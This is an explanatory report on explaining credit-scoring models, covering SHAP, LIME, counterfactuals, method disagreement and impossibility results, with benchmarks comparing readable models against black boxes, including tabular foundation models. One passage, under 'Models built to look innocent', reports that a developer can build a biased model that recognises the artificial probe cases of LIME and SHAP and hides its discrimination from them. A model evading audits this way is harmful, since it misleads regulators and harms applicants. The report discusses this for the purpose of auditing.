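| Order | Credit to card use | Credit to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 5 (from 5% to 10%) | 25 (from 10% to 35%) |
| Missed payment first | 25 (from 10% to 35%) | 5 (from 5% to 10%) |
| Average | 15 | 15 |

The two credits add up to 30 percentage points, the whole difference between 5% and 35%. SHAP appeals to people largely because it accounts for every part of the score exactly once.

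The calculation takes a lot of computing time because the number of groups doubles with each extra feature and passes a million at 20 features, so SHAP programs usually work from a sample. For models made of decision trees, a version called Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute the values exactly, and Schwartz and colleagues describe the time saved as dramatic. Many credit models consist of boosted trees, so lenders can often avoid sampling error, though an exact calculation would still give the refused applicant 15 and 15.

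### Why an attribution is not the effect of a change

The table shows that lower card use would have reduced the applicant's risk from 35% to 10%, but if she reads "high card use: 15 points", she will probably conclude that it would have fallen only to 20%. Removing the missed payment instead would also have cut 25 points, because either change removes the 20-point interaction along with the feature's own 5 points. The two cuts add up to 50 points, but SHAP's scores must add up to the 30 points by which her risk exceeds the baseline. SHAP therefore gives half the interaction to each feature, which divides the credit fairly but understates how much she would gain by paying down her card.

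The choice of baseline can widen the gap between the points a factor receives and the effect of changing it. Suppose the bank compares her with a typical approved customer who has high card use but no missed payment, and whose risk is 10%. All 25 percentage points of the difference in risk now go to the missed payment, and card use gets zero because it is the same for both people. Yet lowering her card use would still cut her risk by 25 points.

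People do read zeros this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had "no effect" on survival in the trial. The rules may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone could not establish that.

The problem does not arise in a model without interactions, such as the toy credit formula, where a feature's credit is exactly the amount the score would drop if the feature returned to its baseline value. In a complex model, a list of credits can hide the combination of features that decided the case. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a report by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, gives the example of late mortgage payments that signal much more risk on a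 balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. It notes that current tools cannot directly identify such interactions.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe changes directly. In the definition that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, take from them, a program searches for the smallest change v to the applicant's data x that reverses the decision:

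minimize ‖v‖ such that decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The example has two equally good answers. Either low card use or no missed payment would have given her a risk of 10% and got her the loan. Both answers are exactly right about the model, and the bank can confirm each by running the model once.

Choosing which counterfactual to give the applicant is difficult. The size of a change depends on the units, as it did when a lender looked for similar borrowers. For large models, programs use shortcuts that may miss the nearest counterfactual. The nearest one may also be useless if it requires something impossible, such as undoing a missed payment. Even a feasible change can alter other features, as with the scorecard.

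A counterfactual also describes only one altered application. If the bank tells an applicant that she would pass with card use of 40%, she will assume that she would also pass with 35%. She would be right if the model had a direction limit on card use, but in an unrestricted model the predicted risk could rise again below 40%.

### When the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used post-hoc methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They worried when the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or disagreed on whether a feature counted towards or against the prediction. One participant had seen methods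 disagree in this last way about a bankruptcy in a loan refusal. Different numbers did not worry them, because the methods use different scales.

The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets:

- On data about criminal defendants, with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings that ran in broadly opposite directions.
- On loan applicants, with 20 features, disagreement was generally stronger.
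- On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top image regions, but two of the gradient methods ranked individual pixels in ways that had almost nothing in common (a correlation of 0.001).

Sampling error does not explain the results for the defendants. Seven features have only 128 possible subsets, so the researchers could compute exact Shapley values, and they gave LIME enough samples for its results to stabilize. On the two tabular datasets, disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which suggests that model complexity contributes to it.

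In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the pair, they chose it two thirds of the time. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, its fit with their intuition and the habit of using it for tabular data. Twelve of 14 people had only arbitrary rules of thumb for resolving disagreements at work, or no idea how to resolve them. The paper's most quoted figure, 86%, comes from this result and means little for such a small group. Still, few participants described a way to test which explanation was right.

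Two methods can disagree without either having made a mistake. In the worked case, 15 points and 25 points are both correct results of different calculations. But if LIME puts postcode first and SHAP puts income first, the bank can send the applicant whichever reason is less embarrassing and defend it as the output of a standard method.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), a paper partly written at Arthur, a company that sells model-monitoring tools, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would leave the bank less choice between explanations, but it would not by itself make the explanations right, since two methods can agree because both miss the same interaction between inputs.

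### Different models with the same attribution

Suppose an applicant uses 50% of her credit limit, and SHAP compares her with a customer who uses none of his and has a risk of 10%. In model A, risk rises steadily with card use and reaches 20% at her level. In model B, it rises to 25% at a card use of 40%, then falls steadily to 20% at her level. If nothing else differs between the two people, SHAP attributes 10 percentage points of her risk to card use in both models, so she can't tell from the attribution which model she faces. Yet if she cuts her card use to 45%, her risk falls to 19% under model A but rises to 22.5% under model B.

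Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs like this exist under broad conditions. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own curve alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case. The theorem does not cover LIME.

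The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside that range. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bends further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

Someone who sees only the attribution now has to decide between two possibilities, such as "more card use raises her risk" and "more card use lowers it". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when one or the other is true. According to the theorem,

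specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

This guarantee has to hold for every model the developer could have trained, including very odd ones. A real credit model may be less odd, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, and picked 20 cases per network. To find the true answers, they raised and lowered each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded much to a feature. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

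They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for an effect above a set size. The check raises no false alarms and catches more than 90% of real effects, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. This is practical for a bank with its own model, but an applicant cannot do it.

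Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether a local explanation reveals anything about how the model would decide other cases. They start with every model the recipient thinks the bank might be using. The decision rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They count an explanation as informative only if it reduces the number of patterns of decisions that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of people.

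By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but become informative if the recipient knows the tree is shallow. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Both become informative with suitable limits on how quickly the output can change, though gradients also need a limit on how quickly the slope can change. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so explaining more cases does not help. The paper conjectures that only models that are already simple can have useful local explanations for every case.

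This standard leaves out some things an applicant may care about, such as errors in her file. If SHAP points to a bankruptcy that never happened, she has found one, even if she has learned nothing about other people's decisions. The results also suggest that a bank could easily improve its explanations by adding what it knows about the model, for example that its trees are shallow or that it never reacts sharply to small changes.

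### A test on credit models

Theorems about all possible models do not show how well the tools work on the models that lenders build. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested the tools on credit card models trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. The researchers treated 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused, and had nine tools name the four features that drove each refusal. Five of the tools were commercial and four were open-source. Six used SHAP and three used LIME.

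Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features had really driven the refusal, the model should usually refuse the look-alike too. In the second, they changed the four features, mostly for the better, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These are the averages for the complex models:

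| How the tool chose four features | Look-alikes the model accepted | Change in predicted risk | Applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The four SHAP tools in the first row were consistently good at picking out what refused applicants had in common, and the model accepted 3% to 6% of look-alikes. With LIME it accepted 20% to 42%, and LIME's worst results were worse than choosing features at random. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their values and ignored the sign, so a feature that had helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusing her. With the worse of these two, the model accepted 24% of look-alikes.

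LIME did far better on logistic regression, which is closer to the linear surrogate LIME fits. Changing the features LIME identified reduced the predicted risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for the SHAP tools in the first row.

Even when a good tool chose the features, changing them would rarely have changed the decision. A look-alike who matches an applicant on four features probably resembles her on dozens of related ones, but the second test changed only four out of hundreds. Blattner and colleagues therefore recommend reading each named feature as a pointer to a group of related features. These groups also explain some of the disagreement between tools. On the complex models, any two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, which rose to 2.25 when the researchers grouped similar features, such as different measures of late payment.

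In a separate task, companies had to find realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They knew which features could change in that time and how much people's records usually changed. Some companies started from the SHAP values and tried changes step by step, while others used programs that search for counterfactuals. For the complex models, the proposed changes were often not enough for approval unless the researchers allowed many of them or made them unrealistically large.

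Blattner and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found LIME better than SHAP on some tabular data, but the two teams tested different things. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature slightly in small networks, whereas Blattner and colleagues looked for the features that set refused applicants apart in much larger models. A lender therefore can't choose a method based on either study and has to test the tools on its own model for its own purpose. FinRegLab likewise found that no tool was best at every task.

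The evaluation could compare the tools with each other and with random choices, but could not show that the features they named were the true causes of a refusal. The credit bureau required the researchers to mask feature names, so they could not test the step that turns features into the reasons a refused borrower reads. They also did not compare the tools with clear-box models. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, which is a reason to want others to repeat the evaluation, although the published results include the tools' failures.

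### Finding faults

An explanation that is only roughly right can still be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online newsgroups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that, for one message, the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and that 99% of those were about atheism. The model had learned a quirk of the message headers and would probably fail elsewhere.

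The researchers could confirm the problem by counting words, so LIME did not have to be exactly right. If it had pointed to a harmless word, they would have wasted a few minutes. A method like this might also have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia networks of the 1990s, but only if somebody had asked it to explain a prediction for an asthmatic patient and the explanation had listed asthma.

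Schwartz and colleagues use SHAP even more cautiously. They train a black box on loan data, train a clear box on the 10 features with the highest SHAP values, and then discard the black box. A misleading SHAP value could make them keep the wrong feature, which might make the clear box less accurate, but it could not give an applicant a false reason because the clear box makes the decision.

### Models built to look innocent

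A developer looking for faults wants the explanation to be right, but a company explaining itself to a regulator may not. As Krishna and colleagues report, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can deliberately build a biased model so that neither LIME nor SHAP reveals the bias. This works because both methods run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. A model that can recognize these cases can behave harmlessly on them while discriminating against real people.

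This shows that the trick is possible, but not that lenders use it. A regulator with full access could look for it by studying the model's decisions on real applications. Outsiders who see only the explanations have much less evidence, and Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 result that auditing local explanations afterwards is hard.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that a person cannot use post-hoc explanations to contest a decision even when the company is honest. It says that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation made by a different system, with "no formal relationship" to the reasoning behind the decision. This is partly fair for LIME, since the surrogate may fit badly, but too strong for SHAP, because exact Shapley values follow from the model's own outputs by a fixed formula. Still, they don't give the applicant a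 step in the model's reasoning that could be shown to be wrong. Leonelli's paper argues for another design and contains no new tests, but Günther and colleagues cite 2026 work by Freiesleben and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about contesting decisions.

### Must an imperfect explanation be wrong?

One of Rudin's arguments against post-hoc explanation is that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be equivalent to it, so a bank could use the explanation to make decisions instead. Any other explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the person reading it doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

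Ribeiro and colleagues concede much of this. They write that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they aim for faithfulness only near one case. The worked example supports Rudin's criticism of surrogates. With equal weights, the surrogate was wrong in all four cells. With a narrow neighbourhood, it was right near the case being explained but gave an impossible risk for someone further away.

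The argument is weaker for explanations that do not try to imitate the model. "With low card use, your risk would have been 10%" is incomplete but true. Given the baseline, the Shapley values of 15 and 15 are also a correct division of 30 points. The danger in both cases is that the reader infers something more, such as that 35% card use would be as good as 40%, or that paying down the card would cut 15 points. Explanations of clear-box models can also be incomplete, as when a bank picks one main reason from a scorecard.

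The remaining difference is how people can check what the explanation leaves out. The applicant can do this herself with a published scorecard, but with a black box somebody has to run the model again. The bank's engineer can do that in seconds and see the risk fall to 10%, while the applicant has only the "15 points" in her letter.

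## Does a clear box cost accuracy?

A bank could give the refused applicant a full scorecard instead of "15 points", but it may believe that the scorecard would let through more bad loans. Many researchers and lenders assume that a readable model must be somewhat less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in an influential 2001 paper that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

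In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) quotes these lines and disputes them for most tabular data with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she told US senators that on such problems, a model small enough to fit on an index card does as well as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he compared complex models only with straight-line formulas and with decision trees that his 1984 software grew one question at a time. Computers can now search directly for the best short tree, and additive models let risk rise and fall along a curve.

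### The FICO challenge

In December 2017 FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, launched a public contest with Google and several universities. FICO released real, anonymized applications from homeowners for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. The data included about 10,000 applications with 23 features from credit records (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*). Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. About half did, so random guessing would be right half the time.

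The clear box that Rudin's team, mostly from Duke University, entered in the contest was probably unusual rather than against the rules, though people often say it broke them. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that the team "did not follow the rules". Rudin gave the senators a similar account of the task. But when FICO announced the results, it said it had asked for models with both high accuracy and explainability. The team's own paper from the time, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says only that the challenge did not necessarily ask for a model that people could read as a whole.

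It received a special award from FICO. First place went to a team from IBM, whose entry was also a clear box. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) prints it in full. It predicts that a borrower will repay if either of these rules applies:

- at least 23 accounts in good standing, a risk estimate of 70 or better, and no more than 63% of the credit limit in use
- at most 22 accounts in good standing, a risk estimate of 76 or better, and no more than 78% of the credit limit in use

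The "risk estimate" summarizes other risk markers, so a refused applicant who reads the rules can see that she needs a higher estimate, but not how to get one.

FICO ranked the entries by how useful their explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction, and by how long those explanations took to read. The winner was therefore not necessarily the most accurate entry. In the IBM team's own tests on the FICO data, its method was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a random forest, a black box in which many decision trees vote.

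The Duke team's clear box did better. It groups the 23 features into ten small scorecards, such as one for late payments, and then combines their results. Chen and colleagues compared it with other models, using both the raw features and features sorted into bands:

| Model | Type | Accuracy, banded features | Accuracy, raw features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | clear box | 73.8% | not applicable |
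| XGBoost (boosted trees) | black box | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | clear box | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Neural network, two layers | black box | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Neural network, eight layers | black box | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Single decision tree | clear box | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | black box | 69.7% | 67.9% |

Banding improved every model it was tried on, and mattered more than the choice between a clear box and a black box. On raw features, XGBoost was a point ahead of logistic regression. The gap almost vanished with banding, which allowed logistic regression to fit curves too.

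The team had more reason to refine its own model than the others, so the table is not a neutral comparison. The random forest also scored 3.4 points lower here than in the IBM team's tests on nearly the same data. That difference is larger than any gap among the top four models, so the test set-up can easily determine which type of model scores higher on this dataset.

Later results are similar and are often reported as AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) found short models that approximately matched black boxes on the FICO data, where boosted trees had an AUC of 0.796. In *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), boosted trees reached 72% accuracy and an AUC of 0.79, against about 70% and 0.77 for logistic regression.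 On these data, a well-made clear box seems to lose little or no accuracy, while a basic one scores a point or two lower than a black box.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Breiman himself noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as every model f, within a given class of models, for which

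error(f) ≤ error(best model in the class) + θ

Here the error is the share of wrong answers on the training data, and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is 74% accurate and θ is 0.01, every model with at least 73% accuracy belongs to the set. The top four models in the table are equally good by that standard, and two of them are clear boxes.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that if the set is large, a simple model is likely to be in it. An analogy is a bundle of wavy curves that all pass close to the same points: if the bundle is thick enough, a smoother curve will fit inside it. Semenova and colleagues add a reason to expect large sets when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may look the same on paper, but one of them loses her job. The argument has four steps:

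1. Noise makes the measured error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and then 20% of the outcomes flip at random. The model is now wrong in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The variance of a yes-or-no error with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variance, results on the training data are a worse guide to new cases. In the paper's bound, the main part of the possible gap between the two grows with the square root of the variance. In this example it would be about 46% wider, other things being equal.
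3. An analyst who checks models on held-out cases sees that the complex ones have learned the noise, and switches to simpler ones. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.
4. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are good. Allowing deeper trees adds bad trees much faster than good ones. The researchers observed this pattern on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions.

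*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) stresses that this holds even if a complex process produced the data. An analyst with noisy records cannot recover that complexity reliably enough to benefit from it.

The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simpler class can approximate the more complex one. Laub and colleagues' work on insurance pricing includes a case where the second condition fails. On artificial data with wavy effects and heavy noise, they measured a prediction loss of 5.17 for a standard linear model and 4.25 for their readable additive network. The linear model did worse despite the noise because straight lines could not follow the waves.

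"Simpler" is also relative. A tree with 200 branches is simpler than a forest of 1,000 trees, but nobody could read it quickly. Even if a good short model exists, people may not be able to find it. The IBM team proved that a central step in its search for rules is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. On larger datasets, its program finds good rules but doesn't guarantee that they are the best. The tolerance θ may also reduce accuracy, since a value of 0.01 allows the simple model to be one percentage point worse.

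When a Rashomon set is large, some applicants will be refused a loan by one good model and accepted by another. Two models that are each right 73% of the time could in principle disagree about as many as 54% of people, if they never made the same mistake, though real models disagree about far fewer. An applicant who reads the chosen model cannot learn from it that an equally accurate one would have approved her loan.

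### Tests on other data

The IBM team compared six readable methods with a random forest on 16 datasets. The forest was more accurate than the best readable method on ten of them, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and a readable method won on the other six. This comparison favors the readable methods, because the best of the six was chosen after the results were known. Some of the rule sets were also long. The one for census data averaged 88 rules and conditions.

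Explainable boosting machines, which add up one curve per feature and terms for some pairs of features, have done better. Liyanage and Thayasivam took the AUCs in the first three rows of this table from the documentation of the software that builds these machines. The last row comes from Schwartz and colleagues.

| Data | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
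| Census income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |

Liyanage and Thayasivam trained the boosting machine on the heart data themselves and got an AUC of 0.887, below the 0.895 listed for logistic regression. Differences in the second or third decimal place mean little on a dataset that small.

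The Lending Club test is closer to a lender's real situation. Schwartz and colleagues trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. About 20% of borrowers defaulted. All three models were weak. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, they would rate the defaulter as riskier only about two times in three, as one might expect when outcomes are noisy. Using 87 features instead of ten barely improved the results. XGBoost did slightly worse, but the researchers did not try hard to optimize it, so this is not strong evidence against it.

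The same study found an odd pair term in the boosting machine that assigned higher risk to people with high salaries and small loans than to people with low salaries and large loans. Because the pattern was visible, the researchers could question whether the model needed it. Adding up to nine pair terms improved the F1 score, which combines missed defaults and false alarms, by at most 0.4%, so a lender could reasonably leave them all out.

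Laub and colleagues used 163,212 Belgian motor insurance policies to predict the number of claims. Their readable network predicted best, with a loss of 0.3788, followed by an ordinary neural network at 0.3795, boosted trees at 0.3798, an explainable boosting machine at 0.3801 and a standard linear model at 0.3803. Less than half a percent separates these five models, so an insurer already using the linear model would have lost little accuracy by keeping it.

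Small differences in accuracy can still be worth money. Schwartz and colleagues cite Alonso and Carbo, who estimated that machine learning could reduce the capital a bank has to hold against its loans by 12.4% to 17%. Their comparison was with traditional methods, though, and a boosting machine might achieve much of the same gain.

### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025 a new type of black box, the tabular foundation model, has made it harder to defend the claim that a clear box is just as accurate. A bank trains an ordinary credit model on its own records. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers have already trained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. TabPFN is the best-known family. The bank gives the model the records and outcomes of past borrowers together with a new application, and the model returns a prediction without further training.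 It never produces a formula for the bank's customers that somebody could print out.

*TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 tabular datasets using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. In June 2025, before the benchmark gained many more entries, two neural networks led with ratings of 1,569 and 1,552, just ahead of LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, with 1,532. None of the 14 highest-rated entries was a clear box, although TabArena also covers explainable boosting machines and logistic regression, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes.

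The rankings have changed a lot since then. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its strongest version beat every model outside its own family by more than 200 points. By September, the top ten were all foundation models or systems that automatically tune and combine many models, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). In the October standings in *TabAbax* (2026), LightGBM ranked 25th out of 99 with 1,411 points, while Google's TabFM had 1,781. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported that LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular had close to 2,000 points.

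These results contradict Rudin's broad claim that tabular problems do not benefit from complex models, since many clearly do. Her narrower claim about noisy outcomes may still hold, because TabArena mixes noisy problems with cleaner ones and Elo counts wins regardless of their size. TabAbax also reports that LightGBM's error would fall by an average of 17% if users could switch to the best method for each dataset. For a loan model with an AUC of 0.80, closing 17% of the distance to 1 would mean an AUC of about 0.83, which any bank would want. But datasets that are nothing like loans may account for much of that average.

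The size of the lead also depends on the benchmark. The ratings imply that TabFM should beat LightGBM on about 89% of datasets in TabArena, but only about 67% in BeyondArena. BeyondArena has 142 datasets, and some of these are not split at random into training and test cases. This matters for lenders because they always use data on earlier borrowers to predict outcomes for later ones, so random splits can make their task look easier than it is.

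TabAbax's developers warn that it may do worse on real data with weak signals because they removed artificial tables with hard-to-predict outcomes from its training data. They have not measured this effect. If it is real and other foundation models share it, the advantage of foundation models would shrink on the problems for which Rudin recommends clear boxes.

A bank can estimate how much accuracy it gives up by using a readable scorecard. It can run a foundation model on past loans and compare the results with those of its best scorecard, which is easier than building a rival model because foundation models need no training. If the results are close, the scorecard loses little accuracy on those loans. If the foundation model is far more accurate, the bank may be able to narrow the gap by looking for a curve or an interaction that the scorecard lacks.

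### What half a percentage point means

Suppose the bank handles 1,000,000 applications a year and its best black box is half a percentage point more accurate than its best clear box. Choosing the clear box then means 5,000 more wrong decisions a year. In some of these, the bank refuses people who would have repaid, and in others it makes loans that fail. The two mistakes hurt different people, so the bank also needs to know how many of the 5,000 are of each kind.

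The bank first has to establish that the gap exists. If a model is right 73% of the time on a test set of 1,000 cases, about a tenth of the FICO data, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a half-point gap would be too small to detect. Measuring it with reasonable confidence would take about 60,000 test cases for each model, or fewer if the bank tests both models on the same people. A large lender has that many records, but most academic studies of credit do not.

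But staff who can read the model can find errors they would otherwise miss. If a fault in the data affects 1% of applications and causes wrong decisions in half of those, correcting it prevents 5,000 mistakes and cancels the black box's lead. Ordinary testing may not reveal the fault, because the test cases usually contain it too. For example, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have looked accurate on any held-out patients from the same hospitals.

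Rudin describes a case from her own work. From 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using notes typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and define the problem better. She says this improved accuracy overall but doesn't give a figure.

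The bank should count only the faults it would have missed with a black box, since tools like LIME can find some of them there too. LIME showed, for example, that a black-box newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. A clear box also prevents mistakes only if someone examines it, so a bank that buys one for its accuracy record alone would accept the 5,000 extra errors without getting this benefit.

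### Images, speech and text

Rudin does not extend the index-card claim to images, speech or text, because they don't meet either condition of the noise argument. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise for a complex model to overfit when it learns fine detail. She expects a good classifier to be right more than 99% of the time. A short formula also has no useful inputs, since a single pixel or sound value means nothing by itself and a word's effect depends on the words around it.

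She argues that networks such as ProtoPNet can be both readable and accurate for images. That is a different claim, because the network still computes its similarity scores from unnamed features.

The division into noisy tables and clean images leaves out some important cases. A hospital that uses scans to predict which patients will develop cancer within five years has raw data and an uncertain outcome. Noise limits how well any model can do, but that doesn't make a formula on pixels workable. Some tables have no noise, and a clear box can still be more accurate than a black box on them if the true rule is simple. One of the IBM team's datasets lists finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the winner is certain. The team's method found the exact rules, three marks in a row, and was right every time, while the random forest was right 98.8% of the time.

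### What else a clear box costs

Building a good clear box takes people's time. Chen and colleagues used the data's documentation to sort 23 features into ten groups, and limited the direction of each effect where FICO had specified it. A model with hundreds of features would need much more of this work. For the Belgian insurance data, Laub and colleagues trained ten models to choose the main features, considered 21 pairs of features, kept five, and then tried 150 combinations of settings. Computing time matters less. An explainable boosting machine took four minutes to train on the census data, and 26 seconds with better settings.

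The IBM team warns that its rules, like decision trees, can change when the training data change slightly. A bank that retrains every year can limit these changes by keeping old rules unless new ones are clearly better, with some further loss of accuracy.

A readable model is easy to copy. A competitor with the two IBM rules could use them the same day, without paying for the data or research. The Duke team doubted from the start that FICO would want to release a fully readable model, even if one existed.

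Applicants can use the rules too. Someone with 25 accounts in good standing, a high enough risk estimate and 65% of her credit in use could borrow from a relative to get down to 63%, apply, and repay the relative a week later. The decision would change even though her risk had not. If many people did this, credit use would predict default less well, and the accuracy measured before the rules were published would no longer apply. Two years of on-time payments are much harder to fake, so a lender can protect itself by giving more weight to features that people can change only by becoming better borrowers.

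A bank can also build a clear box and keep it confidential. Its staff and its regulator could read every step and look for faults, while competitors and applicants would see only the decisions. This makes the system harder to copy or game, but a refused applicant cannot check what the bank's letter tells her.

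## What do the firms that build and buy these systems say and do?

Legislators in the United States and Britain have asked several times whether systems that make decisions about people should be clear boxes. Most of the witnesses had a stake in the answer, because they sold one of the designs, sold tools for explaining it, or had built their careers on it. Their claims may still be true, and anyone can check some of them with simple arithmetic.

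The witnesses also used "transparent" to mean different things. Mike Capps, who sells clear boxes, calls them "transparent". Douglas Merrill, whose company sold explanations of black boxes, told the House of Representatives that its methods made those models "truly transparent". If a law required transparent lending models without defining the word, either product could satisfy it.

### Clear boxes at the Senate forum

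In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of meetings on AI. According to WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina business news site, the seventh meeting, on transparency, was closed to the public, but Schumer published the participants' position papers. Capps hoped to have influenced the 80 or so staff members who attended, because they would write any legislation.

Capps is a co-founder and chief executive of Howso, which sells instance-based learning, the method that decides a new case by looking up similar past ones. He told the senators that black boxes should not decide who gets parole, medical treatment, a college place or credit, but are probably good enough for a customer-service chatbot.

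It makes sense to set stricter rules for some uses than for others, but chatbots were a poor example of a low-risk use. In January 2026 Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on AI, told the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, that Air Canada had been in court for failing to constrain its AI agents. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about bereavement fares. The same chatbot can be harmless when it gives opening hours and do damage when a customer asks about a refund.

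Capps also said that true transparency requires tracing a decision to the source data. Howso's product does this. Anyone can read a scorecard, but it doesn't allow this tracing because each number in it depends on thousands of past borrowers at once. If Congress applied his definition literally, the models that Rudin recommended at the same meeting would not count as transparent. However, Capps said that other methods might also qualify, and he asked regulators to steer developers towards methods like his.

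### Can anyone trace a neural network's output to its data?

According to Capps, nobody can explain a neural network's predictions by referring to its training data. This claim was too strong even in 2023. An engineer can delete a training record, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes. Retraining a large network is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result without it.

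In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied a method from statistics, called influence functions, to neural networks. If there are n training records, deleting record z changes the model's error on a new case x by about

(1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(x) and L(z) are the model's errors on the new case and on the record. ∇L is how fast an error changes as each of the model's internal numbers changes, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves. Roughly, a record has a large influence if learning from it shifted the internal numbers in a direction that strongly affects the error on the new case.

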